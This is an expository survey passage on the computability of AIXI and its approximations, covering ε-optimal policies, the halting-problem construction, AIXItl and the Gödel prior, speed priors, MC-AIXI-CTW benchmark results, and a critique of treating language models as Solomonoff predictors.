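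The iterative total can fall as the program looks further ahead, because some of the futures it has counted turn out to end. For each horizon m, the program can only approach the total from below, and no m is known to be large enough. The value is therefore a limit of limits, which puts it in Δ₃. With a finite lifetime, m is fixed, so even the iterative value is in Δ₂. The recursive definition moves discounted AIXI down one level, from Δ₄ to Δ₃ for the exact policy and from Δ₃ to Δ₂ for an ε-optimal one. In the article, Leike and Hutter call the recursive value "arguably the correct one".

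### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

The recursive value assumes that the agent receives nothing after the percepts stop. Leike and Hutter decline to debate whether it is reasonable for a world to have some chance of ending, and adopt the recursive value for its better computability. Wyeth and Hutter work out what follows for an agent if the missing probability represents death or if it represents ignorance. The choice matters more in their setting, where the agent maximizes a utility function, which can be any continuous function of its history, instead of a sum of rewards.

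Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose a button gives a reward of 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t, with no discounting. The agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more step always gives a higher reward.

If we interpret the missing probability as the chance of death, a history can end after finitely many steps, and the utility function must assign a number to each finite history. Expected utility is then an ordinary average over finite and infinite histories. When utility is a sum of rewards, the natural choice is to count the rewards received before death.

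If the missing probability represents ignorance, the world always continues, but the agent has no probabilities for part of what may happen. Wyeth and Hutter describe this with a set of probability distributions, each of which divides up the missing probability differently. To get a single value from the set, they use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities are not additive. Here it gives the lowest expected utility of any distribution in the set, so the agent plans for the worst case among them.

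The two readings agree for AIXI when 0 is one of the possible rewards and none is negative. The worst possible future then gives a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the pessimistic value equals the recursive one in this case.

The readings can favor different actions when the lowest reward is not 0. In an example from the paper, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). If missing probability means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. Under the pessimistic reading, the agent still receives at least 1, the lowest possible reward, at every step after the environment's predictions end. This adds 2/3 to the value of always choosing action 2, for a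 total of 4/3, so action 2 is now better.

Under the death reading, death is worth more to an agent whose rewards are all negative than any life it could have. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work that finds suicidal behaviour in such agents.

Negative rewards also change the computability of the value. When rewards are never negative, each percept that the program finds can only raise its estimate, but a percept with a negative reward may lower it, so the estimates no longer approach the value from below. Wyeth and Hutter show that under the death reading the value is then not lower semicomputable in general. They prove that the pessimistic value is lower semicomputable whenever the environment and the utility function are, provided that the utility is continuous and never negative. This works because an unfinished history counts as its worst possible continuation, so further computation can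 only raise the estimate. To apply the theorem to bounded negative rewards, we can add a constant that makes them all positive. Under the death reading, adding a constant would change which policy is best, because an agent that lived longer would collect it more often.

Lower semicomputable values do not directly make AIXI easier to approximate, because Leike and Hutter's limit computable ε-optimal policy needs only limit computable values. Values also often stop being lower semicomputable when the agent updates on its history, because updating divides by the history's probability. The agent can leave out this division when it compares actions, as the AIXI equation does.

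They do not regard the pessimistic rule as the final answer, because ignorance alone is no reason to expect the worst. They suggest looking for a principled way to distribute the missing probability, as Solomonoff did by rescaling, but know of no standard method that would keep the mixture lower semicomputable.

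## Approximating AIXI without a known error

In the abstract of their 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter write that AIXI "cannot be approximated using finite computation". This is misleading on its own because it refers to the exactly optimal policy. Their main result, stated in the next sentence, is a limit-computable, ε-optimal version of AIXI. So a program exists whose choices eventually settle on actions that lose less than ε, but it cannot detect when they have settled.

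### A program whose choices settle

The program works in stages and uses the recursive value, which counts every reward the agent receives even if the world later ends. At stage k, it runs the first k candidate programs for k steps each, on the agent's history and on possible futures up to k steps ahead. It adds up the weights of the programs that reproduce the history. For each possible next action, it then finds the plan starting with that action that has the highest weighted reward in the futures it has examined, and divides that reward by the total weight. As k grows, these estimates converge to the actions' true values under ξ.

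To avoid alternating forever between two actions of equal value, the program keeps its current choice unless another action's estimate is more than δ/2 higher, for some small δ. Eventually, all the estimates stay within δ/8 of the true values. From then on, each switch raises the true value of the chosen action by at least δ/4, so the program never returns to an action it has dropped, and the switching stops. No other action's estimate is then more than δ/2 higher, so the final choice is less than δ worse than the best action. Leike and Hutter get the same result by rounding the values to multiples of ε/2 and using a fixed order to choose between acceptable roundings.

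The agent may lose δ at every step, and with geometric discounting these losses total at most δ/(1 − γ). To keep the total loss within ε, the program can set δ = ε(1 − γ), which is 0.01 for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

The tolerance can also shrink over time at any computable rate. The policy remains limit computable, and its value converges to AIXI's. Leike and Hutter conclude that settling for ε-optimal policies is not very restrictive.

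The result depends on how we specify environments. In the standard definition, a program approaches the probability of a whole sequence of percepts from below. In their journal article, Leike and Hutter consider programs that instead approach the probability of the next percept, given the history. This makes no difference to an agent in a single known environment, but the mixture of all such environments is no longer lower semicomputable, as the proof for AIXI requires.

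### Why there is no stopping rule

Value iteration can stop once its table barely changes, because the size of the last change limits the remaining error. The estimates for AIXI have no such limit. Suppose the agent has one step left and must choose between a safe arm that gives a reward of 0.5 and an arm it has never tried. The search has found programs with a total weight of 0.010 that reproduce the agent's history. The untried arm gives a reward of 1 under programs holding 0.002 of that weight and 0 under the rest, so its estimated value is 0.2 and the agent chooses the safe arm.

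The estimate may stay at 0.2 for a billion stages. Then a 7-bit program that has been running all this time finishes printing the history, and in this program the untried arm gives a reward. The program's weight is 2^(−7), or about 0.0078, so the estimate rises to 0.0098/0.0178 = 0.55 and the choice changes.

As with M, the silent programs prevent us from setting an upper limit that would rule out such surprises. For a long history, they also far outweigh the programs already found. If the history contains the results of 100 fair coin tosses, the programs that reproduce it typically have a total weight of about 2^(−100) or less, while the weight of the silent programs does not depend on the history.

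Hutter distinguishes several kinds of computability by what a program can guarantee when it stops.

| Kind of function | What a program can guarantee after a finite time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimable | An interval of any chosen width that contains the true value | Values in a known computable environment |
| Semicomputable | A bound on one side | The Solomonoff prior M(x) |
| Limit computable | No bound on either side | AIXI's values |

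In the last row, the bounds that hold for every value, 0 and 1, are all that we have.

Convergence in the limit doesn't restrict the staged program's choice at any particular stage. If we replaced its first billion choices with random ones, it would still converge to the same actions.

### An agent that would solve the halting problem

Theorem 17 of the 2015 paper (Theorem 25 in the journal article) shows that, for particular universal machines, no program can bound the error.

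Leike and Hutter number all programs from 1 and construct an environment ν with observations 0 and 1 that behaves like ξ until the first 0 arrives. If that 0 is the n-th observation, the agent's next action counts as its answer to whether program n halts. For example, the observations 1110 select program 4. Action α gives a reward of 0.5 at every later step. Action β gives a reward of 1 at every later step if program n halts, and no further percepts if it doesn't. The environment is lower semicomputable because after β it can run program n and produce percepts only once the program halts.

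The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ.

Every environment in ξ keeps one eighth of its weight, so ξ′ is still a universal mixture. A machine can produce ξ′ by simulating ν if its input begins with 0, running the original universal machine on the remaining bits if the input begins with 100, and printing nothing otherwise. Any program for the original machine needs only three more bits on the new one.

ν and ξ give the same probability to every history up to the question, so reaching the question does not change their relative weights. Nobody knows what ξ predicts after each action, but its values lie between 0 and 1, so it contributes between 0 and 1/8 to the value of an action.

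| Program n | Value of α | Value of β |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | Between 1/4 and 3/8 | Between 1/2 and 5/8 |
| Runs forever | Between 1/4 and 3/8 | Between 0 and 1/8 |

If program n halts, β is better by at least 1/8. If it runs forever, α is better by at least 1/8. (The weights 1/2 and 1/8 add up to only 5/8. If we rescale them to add up to one, the difference is at least 1/5.)

A policy guaranteed to be within 1/9 of the optimum after every history can't take the worse action after the question about program n, because that action's value is at least 1/8 below the optimum. The policy therefore takes β exactly when program n halts. If a program could compute this policy, we could find out whether any program halts by giving the policy the history that ends with the question about that program and checking whether it takes β. No program can decide the halting problem, so no program can compute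 such a policy.

A stopping rule would turn the staged program into a program of this kind, so no such rule exists on this machine. The staged program eventually settles on the right answer to each question, but we can't tell when.

The proof requires ν to have more than twice the weight of ξ, because the difference between the actions in ν contributes half of ν's weight and ξ can cancel up to its full weight. On a more ordinary machine, the program for ν would be fairly long, and the other environments could outweigh it.

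### Storing the first actions in a table

An ε-optimal policy has to do well after every history, even one consisting of a million 1s followed by a 0. A weaker requirement is only that the policy's value be close to AIXI's before the first action. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a computable policy meeting this weaker requirement always exists.

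The policy looks up AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table, then takes one fixed action forever. Since the two policies agree for k steps, geometric discounting limits the difference between their initial values to γᵏ, which is below ε for large enough k.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, 22 steps are enough. If there are 2 actions and 4 percepts, the table needs an action for every sequence of up to 21 percepts, or about 5.9 trillion one-bit entries. These take up 733 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive. For ε = 0.01, the policy needs 44 steps and the table has about 10²⁶ entries. In both cases the agent stops responding to its percepts after the table's last step, so it may be far from optimal after some histories.

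The argument works for any policy, including one that collects as little reward as possible. In Leike and Hutter's terms, the values of computable policies are dense among the values of all policies. There can still be numbers between the lowest and the highest value that no policy has. For example, suppose an environment with weight 0.999 gives reward 1 forever if the agent's first action is α, and 0 forever otherwise. Then every policy has a value above 0.999 or below 0.001.

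As with the list of actions for a fixed lifetime, the table exists but the proof doesn't show how to find it. On the machine from Theorem 17, no general method can find it. Suppose a program could produce a suitable table for any ε. Whatever the agent does, the question about program n has some positive probability of coming up, and a program can find a positive lower bound on that probability by computing increasing estimates of it until one is positive. A wrong answer would reduce the agent's expected value by at least this bound times a known discount times the difference in value between the two actions. If ε is smaller than that loss, the table must contain the right answer, so the program could be used to solve the halting problem.

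A policy's value under ξ at the start is the average of its values in all environments, weighted by the prior. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average in 2007 as a measure of intelligence. Even if the computable policy's average is within 0.01 of AIXI's, the two can perform very differently in any environment with a weight below 0.01, where AIXI could get the maximum reward and the computable policy none.

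### Predictors that are close on average

The same problem arises in prediction, where Li and Teng have worked out how large the error in a single environment can be. Their mixture ξ contains only sources that generate sequences without actions and never stop producing output, so the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose we train a predictor that learns from examples, such as a large language model, and produce each training sequence by drawing a source at random from the prior, then drawing a sequence from that source. The predictor with the lowest expected logarithmic loss on such sequences is exactly the mixture ξ. If the prior is Solomonoff's, training would ideally produce Solomonoff's predictor. But a real model has limited capacity and its training is imperfect, so the result is some other predictor ρ with slightly higher loss.

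Li and Teng measure the difference by the expected extra loss of ρ, added up over the whole sequence:

expected value of log₂( ξ(x)/ρ(x) ) ≤ η, for sequences x drawn from ξ.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ξ and ρ. A bound of η = 0.01 is strict, since it allows only a hundredth of a bit of divergence over the entire infinite sequence.

This bound limits only the average error over sources drawn from the prior, whereas the error bound of value iteration holds for every state. The staged program converges, but with no numerical error bound. The bound here may also be hard to obtain in practice, because the training loss is the sum of η and the loss of ξ itself, and the total alone is not enough to separate them.

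For a source μ with prior weight w, Li and Teng prove that

total expected squared error of ρ ≤ 1.1 · ( log₂(1/w) + η/w ),

where 1.1 is the rounded value of e ln 2/(e − 1). They add up the squared errors for every possible next symbol. On binary sequences, this doubles the total compared with Solomonoff's bound, which counts only one symbol. For a source with a complexity of k bits, w is about 2^(−k), so the first term grows in proportion to k and the second one doubles with every additional bit. With η = 0.01, the bounds are as follows.

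| Weight of the source | Bound for the exact mixture | Bound for ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10) | 6.9 | 22 |
| 2^(−20) | 13.9 | 11,500 |
| 2^(−30) | 20.8 | 11.8 million |

The second term arises because only a small share w of the sequences drawn from ξ come from μ. If ρ has an extra loss of L bits on that source, the average rises by about wL. The average is at most η, so L can be as large as about η/w. The proof also has to account for the possibility that ρ offsets this loss by doing better than ξ on other sequences. Li and Teng mark each sequence at random, with probability equal to the probability that it came from μ. The extra loss then splits into three parts, for the marker, the marked sequences and the unmarked ones, none of which can be negative.

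### A predictor that fails after a password

The table gives upper bounds, so the true error could be much smaller. Li and Teng therefore construct predictors whose error is as large as the bound allows, up to a constant factor.

Suppose a source prints a fixed random-looking string, like a password, and then zeros forever. Let q be the probability that ξ gives to the password. After the password, ξ soon gives a high probability to the next symbol being 0. Let ρ make the same predictions as ξ, except that for N steps after the password, it gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each as long as only zeros have followed.

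Each changed prediction adds at most one bit of loss, and only on sequences that begin with the password, so it raises the average loss by at most q. All N changes together raise it by at most qN, so ρ stays within the limit if N is at most η/q. But the source itself always produces the password, so each changed prediction is wrong by 1/2 on both symbols, which adds ¼ + ¼ = ½ to the total squared error. With q = 2^(−20) and η = 0.01, N can be 10,485, and the total error is at least 5,242.

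For the lower bound to match the upper one, q must be close to w, the weight of the source. Li and Teng choose passwords that consist of m ones, a zero, and m further bits. The ones show how long the password is, so no password is the beginning of another. There are 2ᵐ passwords for each m, so at least one of them has a complexity of m bits or more. Li and Teng prove that q is then at most a constant times w. This gives infinitely many sources for which some ρ within the limit has an error of at least a constant times

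K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ),

however small η is.

Li and Teng prove that if we draw the source from the prior, the expected extra squared error of ρ compared with ξ is at most η ln 2, or 0.0069 for η = 0.01. If the source with the password has a weight of 2^(−20), its error of 5,242 adds only 0.005 to this average. The bound on the average needs a separate proof because, if we averaged the bounds for the individual sources, each source would contribute w · η/w = η, and the sum over infinitely many sources would be infinite.

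### Giving rare sources more weight

Li and Teng also consider a predictor that trains on one prior and faces another. Suppose the new prior gives no source more than C times its training weight. On average over the new prior, the extra squared error of ρ, compared with the best mixture for that prior, is at most

ln 2 · ( √(log₂ C) + √(Cη) )².

When C = 1, this reduces to the average bound. If the new prior puts all its weight on one source, C is 1/w and the bound again grows in proportion to η/w.

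A family of sources with a thousandth of the training weight has C = 1,000, and for η = 0.01 the bound is 27.7. If we change the training data so that the family makes up a tenth of it, and the predictor is still within 0.01 of the new mixture, the bound falls to 3.2. Li and Teng see this as a reason to train on more examples of rare but important tasks, including synthetic ones, though this weakens the bound for everything else. Another remedy is to measure the training loss on each family separately and reduce the largest excess loss. The predictor does not need to be given a sequence's family when it makes its predictions.

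They also consider training on the expected square of the loss, which gives more weight to large losses on rare sequences. The η/w term in the error then becomes a constant times √(η/w), where η now measures the excess of the squared loss. The bound also includes a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

A predictor trained on finitely many sequences may also give probability zero to something missing from its training data, which makes its expected extra loss infinite. Li and Teng avoid this by bounding the squared error instead of the logarithmic loss. For sequences of a fixed length, the part of the average extra error caused by the limited number of training sequences falls exponentially as that number grows.

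### Approximations on different machines

For the exact Solomonoff prior, changing the universal machine raises the error bound by at most a constant times c, the number of extra bits that programs for one machine need on the other. Li and Teng show that for approximate predictors the penalty can be much larger. If ρ trains on the prior of one machine and we test it on the prior of another, its average extra error is at most a constant times

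c + 4ᶜ · η.

With η = 0.01, the second term is 0.64 for c = 3 and about 10,500 for c = 10. It doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, but it is small only if η is smaller than 4^(−c).

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, makes a related objection, that two standard defences of Solomonoff's theory conflict. One defence is that the choice of universal machine matters little because the predictions of different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. The other is that the incomputability of these priors matters little because computable approximations exist. Neth's reason is that computable approximations do not always converge with one another.

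For any computable approximation p to a Solomonoff prior, Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence z on which p never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2. A mixture p′ that gives half its weight to p and half to a predictor certain of z is also computable. Each bit of z at least doubles the odds in favour of the second predictor, so after ten bits they are at least 1,024 to 1. The probability that p′ gives the correct bit therefore approaches 1, while the probability from p stays at or below 1/2 however much data arrives.

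The exact priors avoid this problem because they dominate each other. Neth concludes that supporters of Solomonoff prediction must either give up convergence, which they rely on to answer the charge of subjectivity, or accept that the theory is essentially incomputable and cannot guide the inferences of people or machines.

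## Computable agents derived from AIXI

The sum over programs makes AIXI incomputable, and the expectimax tree would make even a computable version very slow. To build an agent that acts within a known time, researchers have limited the programs, penalized long running times, or replaced the programs with simpler models. Each change also narrows the class of competing agents or environments that the performance guarantees cover.

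### AIXItl and the best proven rating

Hutter first considered limiting the sum to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. This agent is computable, but Hutter calls it practically useless. Choosing an action takes about 2^l times as long as brute-force planning in one known environment of the same kind, and its performance guarantee covers only comparisons with agents that also plan by brute force. In chess, it would be superior to a minimax player with computation time t, but such a player is very weak for any reasonable t.

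Hutter's alternative, AIXItl, searches over policies instead of environments. Each candidate is a program that outputs an action and a rating after every history. The rating should not exceed the reward that ξ predicts if the program chooses every action from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest rating. Because a program could give any action a high rating, AIXItl only admits programs with a proof that their ratings never exceed this limit after any history.

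Such proofs can exist even though AIXI's value is incomputable, because a program that skips the division by the history's probability can approach that value from below as it runs for more steps. It can therefore stop after a million steps and print the total so far as a valid rating.

The algorithm limits the length of a program to l, its running time per cycle to t, and the length of a proof to n.

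1. Check every string of n bits to see whether it is a proof, in a fixed formal system, that some program's ratings are never too high. Keep the programs for which it finds one.
2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to t steps. A program that doesn't finish gets a rating of 0.
4. Take the action with the highest rating, receive the percept, and go back to step 3.

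Suppose two programs remain. After some history, one proposes the left lever with a rating of 0.3 and the other proposes the right lever with a rating of 0.6, so AIXItl pulls the right lever. A third program that always prints 0.9 has no influence because it has no proof. In the next cycle a different program may have the highest rating, so every program must be able to continue from situations that others created. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through.

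Step 3 takes on the order of t · 2^l steps per cycle, because there are about 2^l programs and each may run for t steps. With l = 50 and t = 1,000, this is about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ steps, or 36 years per action at a billion steps per second. The proof search runs only once but takes on the order of n² · 2^n steps, or about 6 × 10⁶⁴ for n = 200. Hutter expects n to be much larger than l, so the setup takes longer than any reasonable number of cycles.

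After every history, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as that of any program that meets all three limits. This guarantee does not bound the gap between AIXItl and AIXI. It also covers ratings, not rewards, so AIXItl may do worse than a program that acts well but cannot justify a high rating. Hutter acknowledges that there may be efficient programs whose ratings are valid but have only very long proofs of validity, or none.

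### The Gödel prior

The proof requirement also makes AIXItl vulnerable to Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a sufficiently rich, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. Leike used this theorem to construct a universal machine, which he named the Gödel prior, on which no program ever passes the test.

He uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, as the formal system. Let q be a program that lists all consequences of these axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, q never halts, but no proof from the axioms can show this. For any universal machine U, he builds a second machine, U′. In cycle k, U′ first runs q for k steps. If q has halted, U′ outputs a rating of 2. Otherwise it does what U would do. If the axioms are consistent, the two machines therefore always give the same output, and every program has the same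 length on both.

Peano arithmetic proves that true values never exceed 1, so a rating of 2 is too high. A proof that some program's ratings are valid on U′ must therefore rule out a rating of 2 in every cycle. That would prove that q never halts, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. So the list of admitted programs stays empty, however large t, l and n are, and AIXItl has no program from which to take an action.

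Adding the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom would let us prove that q never halts, but the same construction would then work with a program that searches the stronger system for contradictions. Leike notes that his result extends to every formal system that cannot prove its own consistency.

Leike considers AIXItl "needlessly complicated" as an approximation of AIXI. The staged program for ε-optimal actions becomes computable with a fixed time budget, and it converges as the budget grows, without needing proofs. On U′, AIXItl cannot converge to AIXI as its three limits grow, although Hutter expected that it would in some sense.

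### Speed priors

Under the Solomonoff prior, a 10-bit program has the same weight whether it runs for a second or for a billion years. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior that also penalises slow programs, called the speed prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it together with a variant of their own:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) / (steps that p takes to print x),

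where the sum runs over every program p that prints x. Doubling a program's running time has the same effect on its weight as adding one bit to its length. A 10-bit program that takes a million steps has about the same weight as a 20-bit program that takes a thousand. Schmidhuber's original prior, S_Fast, is the same up to a constant factor, except that it counts the length twice.

The penalty makes a stopping rule possible. Schmidhuber's algorithm works in phases, and phase i runs every program of at most i bits for 2^(i − length) steps. In S_Fast, everything that phase i finds has a total weight of at most 2^(−i), so all phases after the k-th can add no more than 2^(−k). This puts an upper limit on the missing weight, which the Solomonoff prior does not have. After 20 phases, or about 40 million steps, the limit is below one millionth.

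The limit for S_Kt is 2/(k + 1), which falls much more slowly. Getting it below one millionth takes about two million phases, and each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. For both priors, a longer string has a smaller probability, so the program needs more phases to reach the same relative accuracy. Filan and colleagues show that the time needed grows exponentially with the string's length for S_Fast and doubly exponentially for S_Kt.

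We can derive the guarantee for prediction in the same way as for M. Suppose that a program of 100 bits prints the first n symbols of a sequence in n² steps. S_Kt then gives those symbols a probability of at least 2^(−100)/n². Taking logarithms, the total error is at most

100 ln 2 + 2 ln n.

For a million symbols, this bound is 69.3 + 27.6, or about 97, while with M it stays at 69.3 however long the sequence is. Filan and colleagues prove that the extra loss from using S_Kt instead of the true probabilities also grows slowly for random sources, provided that a polynomial-time program can calculate those probabilities to within a constant factor. A polynomial-time program is one whose running time is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input length. For S_Fast, they prove this slow growth only for sequences without randomness, and they suspect it fails for random ones.

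The guarantee implies that neither prior is fast to compute. If a polynomial-time program could approximate S_Kt closely, a second polynomial-time program could use it to print a sequence that the first program predicts wrongly at every step. But S_Kt makes only about log n errors on the first n symbols of any sequence printed by a polynomial-time program. The argument is the same as Putnam's, with polynomial-time programs in place of computable ones.

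Prediction can be faster for individual sequences. If a polynomial-time program prints the sequence, approximating the probabilities of its next symbol takes polynomial time under S_Fast and exponential time under S_Kt. Filan and colleagues also mention a 1989 predictor by Vladimir Vovk that always runs in polynomial time. Unlike S_Kt, it requires limits on the complexity and running time of the sources to be chosen in advance, and its guarantee covers only sources within those limits.

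All these results concern prediction without actions. In the AIXI equation, a speed prior would replace only the sum over programs, so the expectimax tree would be as large as before.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness and colleagues replaced both parts of the equation and produced what they call the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. Their agent, usually known as MC-AIXI-CTW, dates from 2009, and the journal version appeared in 2011. Instead of programs, it uses a mixture of small tree-shaped models, which it computes by context tree weighting (CTW). It plans by Monte Carlo tree search (MC), as the approximate AIμ did.

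A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. One example has three leaves, for histories ending in 1, 00 and 10, and each leaf gives the probability that the next bit is 1. The history 1110 ends in 10, and the leaf for that ending gives a probability of 0.3. A short code describes the shape of each tree, and a tree with a code of c bits has a prior weight of 2^(−c). When the maximum depth is three, the example tree has the five-bit code 10100 and a weight of 1/32.

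Each leaf estimates the probability of the next bit by counting the zeros and ones seen in its context. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the estimated probability of a one is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so three ones and no zeros give 0.875.

Adding up all trees one by one would take a time of order 2 to the power 2^D, where D is the maximum depth. Context tree weighting gets the same total with about D operations per bit, by storing one number at each node of a single large tree:

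P(node) = ½ · (probability from the node's own counts) + ½ · P(left child) · P(right child).

The first term covers the trees that end at this node, and the second covers those that branch there. At the maximum depth, only the first term remains, with full weight.

Suppose D = 1 and the bits 101010 follow an initial 0. One model ignores the context, and its counts give the six bits a probability of 5/1024. The other uses the previous bit. Since 0 always followed 1 and 1 always followed 0, it gives the six bits a probability of 100/1024. Both models have a prior weight of ½, so the second now has a weight of 100/105, or about 95 percent. The first model predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability 0.5, and the second with probability 0.875. The mixture gives 18/21, or about 0.857.

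The agent encodes each percept as a string of bits and uses a separate tree to predict each bit. It adds the bits of its actions to the context, so like ξ, it conditions on actions but never predicts them.

For planning, the agent runs simulated futures, in which the mixture generates the percepts and keeps learning from them. It stores the histories that come up in a search tree and gives each one the average reward of the simulations that passed through it. At each decision it picks the action a with the highest value of

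(estimated value, scaled to between 0 and 1) + C · √( log T(h) / T(ha) ),

where T(h) counts the visits to history h, T(ha) counts how often the agent has tried action a there, and C is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried. Once a simulation leaves the stored tree, it chooses actions at random up to the planning horizon. With more simulations, the estimates converge to the expectimax values under the mixture.

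### Test results

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small tasks without telling it the rules. In the Tiger task, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Listening loses the agent 1 point and correctly locates the tiger with probability 0.85. Opening the door with the gold earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. In Extended Tiger, the agent must stand up before it can open a door, but listening only helps while it is sitting, and the gold is worth 30 points.

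The table lists the resources needed for near-optimal play on eight of the tasks and the average reward per step. The last column gives the result when the agent uses the same model and number of simulations but builds no search tree. Instead, it tries each action, continues at random, and compares the averages.

| Task | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Reward with search tree | Reward without |
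|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
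| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The search tree makes little difference except where the agent has to prepare a later reward. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. The agent achieved the 0.25 points per round that this strategy earns. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the agent can win at most 1/18 (about 0.056) on average against its opponent. On all eight tasks, the agent did at least as well as two earlier learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, where a comparison was possible.

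The ninth task was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ states, where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. With 500 simulations per action, the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

### What remains guaranteed

MC-AIXI-CTW's guarantees apply to environments where the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent steps, and this dependence does not change over time. In these environments, the total squared error in the agent's prediction of any fixed policy's value grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so the average error goes to zero. Veness and colleagues also argue that if the agent can recover from any mistake, its average reward approaches the optimum, though they concede that the argument "isn't completely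 rigorous".

That argument assumes planning to the end of the agent's life, but in the tests the program looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead. Planning over such a short horizon gives no value to information that helps only after that, so the agent also took random actions while it was learning. In Pacman, the probability of a random action was still about 37 percent after 100,000 steps. Veness and colleagues expected the agent to fail on real images or sound, because no suffix tree of manageable size predicts them well.

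The method of Veness and colleagues can use other kinds of context than recent bits. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) runs context tree weighting on logical statements about the history, which makes it easier to give the agent background knowledge. Other work changes only the planner. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, which keeps a mixture of policies and updates their weights according to how well each one predicts the agent's own actions. These predictions replace the exhaustive search. But Self-AIXI keeps the universal mixture over environments, so it remains incomputable unless a mixture over a smaller class replaces it. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, uses no model of the environment. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) still cites the work by Veness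 and colleagues when it calls practical approximations of AIXI "a key area of interest".

### Language models as Solomonoff predictors

Large language models predict far richer data than suffix trees can. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) argue that training such a model approximates the Solomonoff prior, and that its predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word) approximate Solomonoff's predictions.

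Wan and Mei start from arithmetic coding, a standard method that turns any predictor into a compressor. The better the predictor, the shorter the code for a text x. The language model together with this code is therefore a program that prints x. Wan and Mei add a random seed, which determines how the model continues the text, and define M̄(x) as the sum of 2^(−program length) over all seeds. Because these programs are only some of those that print x, M̄(x) can't exceed M(x). Lower training loss means shorter codes, which raises M̄ towards M.

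This connects training loss with program length, but the bound is one-sided and would also hold for a model that gave every token the same probability. The theorem does not limit how far M̄ may lie below M. Without such a limit, we cannot conclude that their predictions are close, because each prediction is a ratio of two such values.

Under Wan and Mei's formula, the ratio of M to M̄ grows at least as fast as 4^t, where t is the number of tokens in the text. Their code uses about two extra bits per token, so M̄ is smaller than the language model's probability by a factor of at least about 4^t. By dominance, M is never smaller than that probability times a fixed constant. At 100 tokens, 4^t is already about 10⁶⁰. Most of this gap comes from the choice of code, since a lemma by Filan and colleagues shows that about two extra bits are enough for the whole text. When Wan and Mei rescale M̄'s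 predictions to add up to one, the 4^t factor cancels and they recover the language model's predictions. This confirms the link between M̄ and the language model, but not the link between M̄ and M.

The language model's weights should also be part of the program. Wan and Mei leave them out by building the model into the universal machine. By the invariance theorem, this changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. For the smallest model they tested, which has 3 billion weights of 16 bits each, that constant is up to 48 billion bits. On a machine without the model built in, the bound on total error for a source of that complexity is about 33 billion, which is too large to be informative about a typical text.

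Wan and Mei use Solomonoff's convergence theorem to explain why language models learn from examples in the prompt and improve with more parameters. But the theorem holds for the exact Solomonoff prior M. Every language model is computable, so by Putnam's argument there are computable sequences it never learns. Li and Teng's robustness bounds do not justify applying the theorem to language models either, because they assume that the training data come from the prior, for example as the output of random programs, whereas language models learn mostly from text that people wrote.

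Wan and Mei tested a rule for choosing examples by giving four language models ten worked examples in the prompt and asking them to classify spam messages, emotions or news articles. In one condition, the examples were those where the model had given the right answer the lowest probability, and in the other, the highest. The low-probability examples gave better accuracy in all twelve comparisons, with gains ranging from 0.1 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model on emotions to 13.5 points for a 3-billion-parameter model on spam.

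Wan and Mei derived this rule from Solomonoff's theorem, but we would expect difficult examples to be more informative than easy ones even without the theorem. They report no results for randomly chosen examples, so the difference may arise partly because the easiest examples are unusually uninformative. Classification accuracy also does not measure how close a model's predictions are to those of M.

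## How the choice of universal Turing machine changes AIXI's behaviour

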